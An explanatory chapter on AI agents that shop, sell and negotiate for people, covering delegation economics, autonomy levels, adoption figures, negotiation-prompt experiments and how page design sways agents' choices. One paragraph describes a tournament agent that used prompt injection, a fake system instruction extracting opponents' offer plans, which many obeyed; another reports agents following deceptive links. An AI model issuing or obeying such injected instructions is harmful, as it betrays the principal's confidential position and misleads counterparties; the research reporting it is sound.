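# How people work with AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for them

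## What it means to hand a transaction to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions as well as giving answers. It can open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and, once given a means of payment, spend money. In the last two years, a growing number of companies have offered such agents to people who want to buy or sell things. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, who bears the result. Delegation means giving the agent a task and some authority to decide. The industry calls the field "agentic commerce". Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, distinguishes it from "agentic shopping", which covers finding, comparing and recommending products. Agentic commerce also includes checkout, delegated payment and whatever happens after the sale.

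### The stages of a delegated transaction

Suppose Ruth has worn-out walking shoes and a bicycle she no longer rides. She asks an AI agent to replace the shoes and sell the bicycle. Both jobs are easy but tedious, and tedium is the usual reason for delegating. Each job goes through the same eight stages, though buying from a shop and selling to a stranger involve different work.

| Stage | The shoes | The bicycle |
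|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ruth gives her size, her budget and what was wrong with the old pair | Ruth describes the bicycle and names the lowest price she would take |
| Search | The agent looks through shops and listings | The agent advertises and looks for buyers |
| Choice | It settles on one pair or a few | It decides which enquiries to pursue |
| Negotiation | Often none, or a discount code | Offers and counteroffers with a buyer or the buyer's agent |
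| Confirmation | Ruth approves the pair, unless she has waived this | Ruth approves the price, unless she has waived this |
| Payment | The agent pays from her card or wallet | The buyer pays Ruth |
| Delivery | The shoes arrive | The buyer collects the bicycle |
| Dispute | The shoes pinch and Ruth wants a refund | The buyer finds that the gears slip and wants one too |

At some point the transaction reaches a commitment, a step that binds the principal or spends her money. An agent that misreads Ruth while searching wastes a little computing time, but if it also pays, she loses the price of a pair of shoes. In the bicycle sale, the commitment can come earlier than the table suggests. An agent that writes "yes, $200" to the counterparty (whoever is on the other side of the deal) has made a promise in Ruth's name before anyone has paid.

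### Why delegate at all

The economic case goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets shapes how people organise their business. These transaction costs are the effort and expense of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, and that the structure of markets will change as a result.

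On this account, people have two reasons to use an agent. It may decide better than they would, because they lack the information or the patience. Or it may decide about as well, possibly a bit worse, but save them so much effort that it is still worth using. Ruth can sensibly accept slightly worse shoes in return for a free evening, and a test that scores only the shoes would not count the time she saved.

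Bargaining should change more than shopping. People who haggle want to finish quickly, but an agent's limiting resource is computing power, so Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiations earlier, run many at once and keep going for longer. Ruth would never write to forty possible buyers about a $200 bicycle, but her agent could, and might sell a bicycle that would otherwise have stayed in the shed. A small precedent is Project Deal, a pilot among 69 Anthropic employees in which agents on both sides closed 186 deals, according to Digital Commerce 360.

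Everybody else's agent can do the same, which creates a problem. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications: when AI lets people write tailored cover letters with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. A bicycle seller with four hundred messages from bargain-hunting agents has much the same problem. Shops may also respond to sharper buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. The chapter draws on theory and earlier markets, and leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

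Agents are predicted to catch on first where people already hire human intermediaries, as in property and job search. In LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi gives three reasons why such intermediaries exist: they cost less than doing the work oneself, they know things the customer does not, or they have done the same deal many more times. Hardly anyone hires an intermediary for ordinary retail purchases such as shoes, yet many of the agents that companies launched in 2025 and 2026 are aimed at ordinary retail. By this reasoning, agents have less to offer there.

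### The principal-agent problem

Anyone who acts through someone else runs into what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent knows more about the job than the principal does, the principal cannot watch all of it, and the two want somewhat different things. An estate agent on a percentage fee gains little by holding out for another $5,000 and has to work another week to get it, so a quick sale suits the agent better than the owner. Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989) describes the two standard kinds of contract for such cases, one that pays for the agent's behaviour, which requires watching it, and one that pays for the outcome. Reputation also helps, because an agent who cheats one client may lose future ones.

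Most of this changes when the agent is software. A commission won't make it work harder, because it gets no utility from money, as Shahidi and colleagues put it. Nor does it have any laziness to overcome. It is still hard to find out what the principal wants and to get the agent to respect it, and the classic problem assumes the principal's wishes are already known. That is nearly true for the bicycle, since Ruth cares about the price and how soon it sells. Buying shoes involves fit, comfort, looks, durability and cost, and a small error in conveying any of these preferences can spoil the result.

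Many people use copies of the same AI agent, so its flaws also spread further than those of a bad estate agent, who spoils sales in one town. If a shopping agent tends to pick whichever product comes first on the page, that bias shows up on the same day in the purchases of everyone who uses it.

An AI agent also has no career or reputation of its own to protect. Its provider does have a reputation to protect, but it also plans to make money. Meta's agent Muse is free to use, although agents cost more to run than chatbots. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta hopes to cover the expense with transaction fees on the purchases its agents make. Such fees give Meta an interest in Ruth buying new shoes even if a cobbler could mend her old ones. This doesn't prove that Muse pushes people to buy. But the conflict of interest lies with a company Ruth never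 deals with directly, rather than with the agent itself, as it would if the agent were human.

How much this matters depends partly on who chose the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user chooses and takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shop or platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent needs no setup, works smoothly with the shop's systems and can use data that outsiders don't see. But it may favour the platform's interests, for example by not mentioning that a rival sells a better product for less. A user-chosen agent can compare shops and remember the user's preferences, but the user has to configure it and perhaps pay for it, and shops may block it.

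Online marketplaces often do not admit agents that users choose themselves. Amazon and eBay forbid certain AI agents on their sites, according to Digital Commerce 360, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, as LaMontagne reports. (*The Coasean Singularity* has five authors, one of whom works for Amazon; they write that the views are theirs alone.) In practice, it can also be hard to separate agents that users choose from agents that a marketplace supplies. Few people will build their own model, so even a user-chosen agent comes from some company. If Ruth has Muse advertise her bicycle on Facebook Marketplace, she has chosen the agent herself, but the company that supplies it also runs the market.

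### From advice to full autonomy

Designers of automated machinery have thought about partial delegation for decades. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated underwater equipment. At level one the human does everything. The computer lists the options at level two, narrows them to a few at level three, and suggests one at level four. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time. At level seven it acts and reports afterwards, at level eight it reports only if asked, and at level nine it reports only if it decides to. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

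The scale fits shopping well. A chatbot that recommends three pairs of shoes is at level three. "Confirm first", where the agent prepares a purchase and waits for the user's approval, is level five. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a single level is too crude for a whole system, so they split the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each with its own level. Ruth might let the agent search unsupervised but insist on pressing the pay button herself.

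*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) adapts the idea to online shops with a ladder of five actions: recommend, shortlist, put in the cart, go to checkout, and purchase. To decide how far an agent may go alone, the paper reduces these to three answers, which are don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically. In its example, an agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow footwear and finds a discounted wide-toed sneaker that suits her taste almost exactly. Even with so close a match, whether the agent should buy depends on how good the product information is, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with what she normally pays, and whether the "only two left" notice is credible.

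### How much people use these agents in late 2026

Ruth would have many agents to choose from. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that about 200 agents were making payments in October through Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe. They include Muse, xAI's Grok Bot and an assistant called Instinct. OpenAI had built a checkout inside ChatGPT, but in March it moved towards apps and integrations that give retailers more control, according to Digital Commerce 360. In November it unveiled a wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Retailers also have their own assistants, including Walmart's Sparky and Home Depot's Magic Apron.

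Whether Ruth would get the right shoes is less certain. In the autumn Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or at least a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Three products are a narrow basis for a general success rate, but these are everyday purchases, and nobody designed them to trick the agents.

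Reports of how widely people use agents vary greatly, mostly because they count different things. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a fraud-prevention company, distinguishes three measures. AI-referred traffic consists of people who click through to a shop from an assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. An agentic order is one the agent itself placed.

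AI tools send retailers a fast-growing but still small share of their traffic. Over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday period of 2026, Adobe measured 91% more AI-generated traffic to US retail sites than a year before, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic. Agentic orders are even rarer. Landymore reports that Stripe recorded $20 million of them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, equal to 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it processed over the same days a year earlier.

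On Forter's network, meanwhile, agentic orders were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 base was tiny. Forter sees only the merchants that use its services, so its shares may not hold elsewhere, but they show how quickly the field is changing. Muse, which Meta introduced in September, placed 53% of agentic orders in the week before Cyber Monday, ahead of Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. The share of agentic orders placed through a shop's ordinary web pages, with the agent clicking and typing as a person would, rose from only 15% in early September to 80% by late November, when the rest used a commerce protocol, a standard that shops use to hand their checkout to the agent.

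The average agentic order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agents may not be the cause of the difference, since early users may be richer or may reserve the agent for larger purchases.

Before the holiday season, the software company Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending over Cyber Week, or about 21%. International Business Times compared this with autonomous agents' share of transactions, which was less than 1%, and called the outcome a disappointment. That seems fair as a judgment of agents that buy things, but the comparison doesn't test Salesforce's projection, because spending that AI "drives" can include purchases people make themselves after asking a chatbot about a product.

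Longer-term forecasts are even less precise. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* cites McKinsey's figure of up to $1 trillion in retail revenue by 2030, while her article on *The Coasean Singularity* mentions an estimate of $175 billion for agentic commerce by the same year. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the *New York Times* that people who try the technology seem to come back, but he also said it was three months old, which is too short a time to establish a trend.

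### What people say they would delegate

In a survey often cited in this field, 74% of 25,590 people said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. The consultancy Accenture ran the survey online in 16 countries between 7 and 22 January 2026 and published it in *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). Shimizu and colleagues cite the results from a news article.

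People who repeat these numbers often leave out the conditions attached to them. The 74% would have an agent carry out specific jobs, such as negotiating a deal or reordering something, provided that it acts strictly on instruction. Another 32% would let it decide what to buy within limits, and Accenture's web summary adds the condition that they make the payment themselves. Fully autonomous purchasing appeals to 9%. When Wright and colleagues looked at the steps of a purchase separately, people were least open to autonomous decisions about payment, at 12%. The same publication also reports that 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them, but that figure comes from a different question and matches the first only by coincidence.

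Willingness also varies with the type of purchase. For recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, 12.5% of respondents would accept autonomous buying, compared with 7% to 8.6% for the other four types. As autonomy increases, willingness falls most steeply for travel and for the lifestyle group, which includes fashion purchases such as Ruth's shoes. Respondents were most open to autonomy in negotiation and in dealing with problems after the sale, so haggling over the bicycle may be the part people would be most willing to hand over.

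A survey of intentions is decent evidence of how people's answers rank against each other, but poor evidence of how many people would do what they say. The same people answered all the questions, so whatever made them too enthusiastic or too wary probably affected every answer, and a drop from 74% to 9% is too large to be an accident of wording. But they risked nothing by saying yes to an imaginary agent, and they answered eight months before Muse existed. Accenture also advises companies on preparing for this market, and it tested some of its hypotheses further on a synthetic panel of simulated respondents. The 9% can't be compared directly with the less than 1% of transactions that agents handled in November, because one is a share of people and the other a share of purchases.

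Surveys that ask about experience avoid part of this difficulty. Gartner (2026) surveyed 846 US consumers in late 2025, and 54% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Those numbers fit Accenture's ordering, with far more people happy to take help from AI than to let it handle the payment. A published rate of repeat purchases among people who have already let an agent pay would be better evidence than any of these surveys.

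## Telling the agent what you want

Ruth has to tell her agent what she wants before it can act for her, and she will almost certainly tell it too little. She will leave out some things because a human assistant would take them for granted, such as that she needs one left shoe and one right. She doesn't yet know all her own preferences, and may find out that she can't stand bright laces only when she sees a pair. She also can't foresee every offer, such as last year's model at a steep discount with no right of return.

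Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. *Agentic Interactions* (2025), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, treats a prompt, the written instruction to an agent, as an incomplete contract. A language model fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely, so the agent may pursue an aim that resembles the principal's but differs from it. Imas and colleagues call this danger "specification hazard".

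People also change their minds as they go. A post on the economics site Knowledge Problem describes delegation as a loop in which people see outcomes, discover what they prefer and instruct the agent again. This works well for coffee, which Ruth buys every fortnight, but less well for walking shoes, because she discovers a mistake only after she is wearing them and doesn't buy another pair for years.

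### Two prompts for the same shoes

Suppose Ruth writes, "Buy me walking shoes, size 8, for no more than $150." The agent finds a well-reviewed, non-returnable pair in standard width, reduced from $180 to $129. The shoes meet her size and price requirements, so the agent buys them.

Now suppose she writes: "I want walking shoes in size 8. A plain pair is worth about $90 to me. I'd pay $40 more for a wide toe, because my last pair pinched, and $25 more for soles a cobbler can replace. Take off $30 if I can't send them back." The same pair is now worth $90 − $30 = $60 to her, so the agent turns it down at $129.

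The price cap can also exclude a good purchase. A wide pair with replaceable soles and free returns, priced at $152, is $2 over the cap in the first instruction. Under the second instruction, it is worth $90 + $40 + $25 = $155, so the agent should buy it.

Few people could write the second prompt, because hardly anyone knows what a wide toe is worth to them in dollars. But a rougher prompt, such as "They must be wide, and I must be able to return them," would have ruled out the $129 pair without any arithmetic.

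### Ways of supplying preferences

A written prompt is quick, but it contains only what occurred to the writer at the time. An interview can bring out the rest. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the staff pilot mentioned earlier, Claude asked each participant about goods, prices and negotiating style, and the answers became the agent's instructions. Ruth might never think to mention returns, but she could answer a question about them at once. An interview does take up some of the time she hoped to save. In *Ghosts of Electricity*, Imas and Rohit Krishnan argue that the effort is worthwhile because eliciting preferences with AI improves the match between people and what they get.

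Purchase history takes no effort to provide, but it is easy to misread. Ruth's history shows that she bought the shoes that pinched and kept them for years. An agent that learns from it could reasonably conclude that she loved them and order another pair.

A hard limit such as a budget is easy to state and check. It protects Ruth from the worst overspending, but it gives the agent no guidance on offers below the limit, and in a negotiation it may raise the price. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarises a study in which agents haggled with each other. Users with high budgets paid on average 10% more for the same products than users with low budgets, apparently because an agent with money to spare has less reason to push. With low budgets, some agents, especially weaker ones, kept demanding reductions after the seller had named its minimum, and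 the talks stalled. So if Ruth expects to pay $100 but could pay up to $150, she may do better to give the agent the lower figure and have it ask before going higher.

That would be consultation during the task, which is the best way to deal with offers nobody foresaw, because Ruth can judge an actual pair of shoes instead of an imaginary one. How much consultation she wants is a separate choice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people in a bargaining game, distinguishes three roles for an agent: an advisor recommends moves, a coach comments on the user's own moves, and a delegate makes the moves itself. With an advisor or a coach, Ruth would still do much of the work.

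Together, a short interview, a cap and an instruction to ask about anything odd would guard against most of what could go wrong with the shoes. But even an agent that knew her tastes perfectly would need her permission to buy them.

### Same car, same goal, different authors

Ruth has difficulty with the shoes because she has to know what she wants and put it into words that an agent will act on. Imas and colleagues isolated the second problem by giving everyone the same goal.

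Participants wrote instructions for agents that would bargain over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Each person wrote one "strategic playbook" for the buyer and another for the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. These were their reservation prices, the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. The agreed price would divide the $4,000 difference, called the bargaining surplus, between the two sides. At $19,000, for example, the buyer would gain $3,000 and the seller $1,000. If the agents failed to agree, both sides would gain nothing.

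Each prompt writer's bonus was their average surplus in the two roles, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the difference earned $2. The researchers showed the prompt writers examples of good and bad prompts and let them simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their prompts. People in a separate group bargained with each other in real time over the same car, each in a single role.

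eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* summarizes the study and reports several of its numbers. eLLMo sells simulated buyers for testing web pages, and the finding that prompts matter a great deal suits its business, so its interpretation deserves more caution than its figures. The summary lists 299 participants in the agent group and 304 in the human group. Every agent ran on the same model, and buyers' agents negotiated with sellers' agents in a round-robin tournament, with up to 12 rounds of offers per negotiation.

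An agent could do well in a single negotiation because it had a good prompt or because it faced a soft opponent. In the tournament, each agent met many opponents, so the researchers could separate the two effects. Who wrote the agents' prompts accounted for about 73% of the variation in how they divided the surplus, while randomness in the model accounted for only a small share.

The variance in outcomes was 16.5% higher when people delegated to agents that shared a model than when people bargained for themselves, although many people had expected a shared model to make outcomes more alike. The difference is modest, about 8% in standard deviation, and Imas and colleagues describe the spread only as "if anything" greater. It is safer to conclude that delegation did not narrow the spread.

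Deals were also less even, with about 35% of the human deals splitting the surplus equally, compared with 14% of the agents' deals. eLLMo attributes this to social norms weakening when people aren't present. The task may also have contributed, since someone asked to write a strategy for winning surplus is unlikely to tell the agent to be fair, even if they would feel awkward taking $3,500 of the $4,000 surplus in a live negotiation.

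The agents never learned who had written their instructions, yet the writer's gender and personality helped to predict the result. Women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained for themselves, but eLLMo reports that agents selling for women did better than agents selling for men. This difference could only have come from the text of the prompts, but the result doesn't show which features of the text caused it. The writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics, personality and attitudes to risk, together explained 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, while a numerical encoding of the prompts' wording explained 63%.

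Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the skill of instructing an agent to serve one's own objective, and they warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Their abstract attributes differences in fluency to people's individual types, whereas eLLMo describes fluency as the part that measured traits don't explain. The figures suggest that traits predict some of it but not most of it, so knowing someone's age, gender and personality would be a poor way to guess how well their agent bargains. eLLMo adds that participants instructed buyers better than sellers, so the same person can be more fluent in one role than in the other.

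The experiment covered only the price of one car, with a couple of dollars at stake for each participant. Negotiating instructions would matter far less in a shop with fixed prices. On the other hand, the researchers told participants exactly what to want. Instructions can go wrong in more ways when people also have to work out and describe their own tastes, as Ruth does with shoes.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

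A larger contest offers more detail about what good instructions contain. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held an online negotiation competition for which 278 participants from more than 40 countries produced 451 AI agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations with each other. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues reported the results in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026).

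Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that participants could first refine their prompts by having the agent bargain over a used lamp, then test them on an unfamiliar negotiation. In the tournament, the agents haggled over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The last two involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading something they cared little about for something they cared about more. The researchers measured the value each agent claimed, the value the pair created together, how efficiently they negotiated, and how satisfied the counterparty said it was (its "subjective value").

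Many participants assumed that a tough agent would win. One of them built "The Art of the Deal" and ordered it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents often walked away from it. It also struggled to claim value for itself, since an agent earns nothing from a deal that falls through. A rival called "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, because "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist," and to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well on reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and satisfying the other side.

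Across the tournament, warmer agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while more dominant agents tended to claim a larger share. Warmer agents expressed more gratitude and asked more questions, and both habits were associated with reaching deals. Dominant agents typically had longer conversations, which were more likely to end without a deal.

Therapist 2.0 was both warm and dominant, a combination that people find hard to keep up. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that software can manage it because it doesn't tire, take offence or let one negotiation affect the next. If so, Ruth could ask her agent to be both friendlier and firmer over the bicycle than she could be herself.

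The overall winner, NegoMate, owed its success to preparation. Before each of its almost 400 negotiations, its prompt made it work through its role and objectives, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Negotiation textbooks have recommended this for decades, but people rarely do it thoroughly. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent its opponents a fake system instruction asking for their opening, middle and final offers, with an assurance that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many of them complied. This made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but it came in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction.

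The case for warmth is weaker than the size of the tournament suggests. Participants chose their own styles, so those who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The overall ranking counted the other side's satisfaction, which favours a pleasant agent, although warm agents also did better on the other measures. The agents negotiated only with other agents and never dealt with them again, so reputation couldn't help or hurt them. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and can't easily leave the negotiation. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Ruth therefore gains little by telling her agent to be aggressive, and probably gains more by telling it when to walk away.

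### What a description gives away

Most advice on writing prompts is to give the model more context, but this has a drawback when a seller is listening. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a seller could work out from a conversation how much the buyer was willing to pay.

A buyer agent talked to a seller agent about wireless headphones for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's prompt contained one of six budgets between $50 and $500 and a strict order to keep it secret. In the other half, the prompt gave no dollar amount but described a person, such as a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", a consultant who travels a lot, or a serious audiophile. The researchers had privately matched each description to one of the six budgets. Afterwards, a third agent, which had no price list, read the conversation and estimated the most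 the buyer would pay.

With descriptions, the estimates rose almost exactly a dollar for every extra dollar the researchers had assigned (a slope of 1.00), and the averages ranged from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. With secret budgets, the slope was only 0.21, and the average estimates stayed between $111 and $222. An agent can evidently keep a stated budget secret fairly well, yet reveal much the same information through its behaviour. Alavi and Nozari call the mechanism "role coherence", meaning that a model representing a particular kind of person shops as that person would.

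They first tried to remove the signal by rewriting the descriptions without any words about money, which lowered the slope to 0.85. Then they went back to the original conversations and deleted everything that identified the buyer, such as jobs, hobbies and possessions, but the slope was still 0.93. A seller could still draw conclusions from what the agents said about products and prices. The student's agent had raised concerns about a $40 difference between two pairs, while the audiophile's agent had asked about driver impedance and not objected to a price of $399.99.

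No real students or audiophiles took part, so "willingness to pay" here means the amount the researchers assigned to each character. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so the result partly shows that the model's outputs match the researchers' assumptions about what a consultant spends on headphones. Different descriptions written for the same $300 target produced average estimates from $290 to $480, so a seller relying on the method could be badly wrong about an individual. When the researchers removed the dollar amounts from the conversations, the estimator still ranked the buyers correctly but estimated that the audiophile would pay $1,390 for headphones. No buyer paid more because of the information revealed. The seller had fixed prices, permission to give a 10% discount and instructions to be honest. The study shows that the information reaches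 the seller, but it does not show what a real seller would gain from it.

Alavi and Nozari conclude that no wording of the prompt can prevent the leak, but their evidence is narrower. They edited finished conversations and did not test an agent told to ask every seller the same neutral questions. They propose three untested defences. An intermediary could turn the personal description into a generic request before it reaches the seller, the agent could present a different persona in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. All three give up some personalisation. A simpler precaution for Ruth is to describe the shoes instead of herself. "Wide toe, replaceable soles" gives the agent most of what it needs and reveals less about her than "retired lawyer, walks in the Alps every summer".

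### Better questions and better models

An empty text box favours people who already know what to write in it. Practice alone doesn't seem to remove this advantage, because participants in the car experiment could run as many simulations as they liked and their results still differed widely. Guided questions look more promising. The list that NegoMate worked through could become a form that asks everyone what matters most, what they would give up for it and when the agent should walk away. An interface could also show Ruth three real pairs and ask which she would buy and why, which suits people who work out what they want by looking at things. But both experiments had people write their own prompts, so the benefit of such interfaces is inferred from what went wrong without them.

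The results also suggest keeping one record of what the agent knows about Ruth and another of what it may tell a seller. A good price alone doesn't show that the agent understood her. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recommends also checking whether an agent's strategy fits the person's intentions and tolerance for risk. If Ruth needs the bicycle gone by Friday, an agent that holds out for another $20 and loses the buyer has misread her, even if holding out would often have worked.

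Better models may make some of this skill unnecessary. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or beat business students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course, even though the students had had a semester of teaching and coaching just before the task. Someone who tells such an agent only to get the best price may do better than someone who writes a detailed but mediocre playbook. But Imas and colleagues saw "not much of a difference" when they looked at better models in the car experiment, possibly because a more capable model also follows bad instructions more faithfully. Their result dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap in bargaining technique could well be smaller now.

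The gap in preferences is different because no model, however capable, can infer from "size 8, under $150" that Ruth's last pair pinched. It can detect that information is missing and ask her for it, but many of the agents in Visa's autumn test failed to do so.

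## How agents choose products and how sellers can influence them

Suppose Ruth's agent has asked the right questions, and she has told it that she wants shoes with a wide toe, free returns and a price under $150. It still has to find shoes, narrow them to a shortlist and pick a pair. Almost all the information it finds along the way comes from pages designed to sell shoes.

### What the agent reads

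An agent can read a shop's page from a screenshot, the page's code, or the accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page's text, buttons and links. Some shops may send agents a plain list of products and prices instead of a page.

The format in which an agent receives a page limits what it can notice, but the agent may still miss information it receives. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested a link that secretly led to another site. All five of their agents received a screenshot, which showed nothing wrong, and the accessibility tree, which contained the real address. With only a general warning about untrustworthy websites, all five followed the link every time.

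OpenAI says ChatGPT's shopping research tool reads and cites product pages on public retail sites, but can get prices and availability wrong. ChatGPT bases its shortlist on the user's question, saved memories and any custom instructions, such as a preference for affordable options. It also uses prices, product descriptions and reviews, Search Engine Land reported in 2025, citing OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that the product results are not ads. An assistant might still favour its own provider in other ways, and sellers can still influence the results through the descriptions they write and the prices they set.

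This documentation lists the factors in an agent's choice but not how much each one matters. Researchers can estimate that by randomly changing a shop's pages and recording what the agent buys.

### A shop that reshuffles its shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers prompted the agent to choose something that would suit a typical person and gave no other preferences.

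For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three badges: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only a few were left. Because positions and badges were random, they could separate the effect of a badge from the quality of the product.

They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics. It gives each product *j* a score *U* and turns the scores into probabilities:

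P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / (exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>))

Each feature adds a fixed amount to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by a fixed factor. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The badge raises the odds to 0.32, a probability of 24%. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates, starting from 10% each time.

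| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price 10% higher | 9% | 9% | 8% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Claude would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. A shop therefore can't sell a single position that is best for every agent. It can still sell prominence, because a "Sponsored" product usually gets a better position, though the badge itself slightly deters agents.

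Most of these responses are in a reasonable direction. Ratings and reviews are some evidence of quality, and a shop's endorsement may be too. Position carried no information in ACES because it was random. In a real shop that ranks products by relevance, an agent that trusts the top row would make fewer mistakes, unless someone had paid for the ranking.

The agents were much better at obeying clear instructions than at spotting small advantages. The newest models almost never failed when the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand. But among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed one rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials. Ruth should therefore tell the agent that she needs a wide toe rather than count on it to notice that one pair has it.

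Telling the agents to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position effect remained. The effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a text-only list, so it doesn't come from the way models process pictures.

These patterns can change with a new version of a model. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products. All the models in ACES are from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers in the table are probably out of date.

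ACES had no human shoppers for comparison. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same pairs of products. The agents read page code and saw no images. People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points in response to product order, 5 to ratings, 9.4 to price and 9.9 to persuasive lines such as "This product is a best seller!" Some of the agents' choices shifted by more than 90 points.

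A large shift in an agent's choices can be reasonable. If two kettles differ only in price, a sensible agent with no other instructions should pick the cheaper one every time, while 30 people with different tastes will split between them. Changing the order of the products is a better test for mistakes, because nobody has a good reason to prefer the product they saw first.

### What a sales claim is worth

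A choice rate of 100% shows that a claim works, but not how much it could cost a buyer. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect in money. They showed an agent two matched products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the price increase the sentence's "price-equivalent". The product with the added sentence came first in exactly half of the trials, to balance out any preference for the first option.

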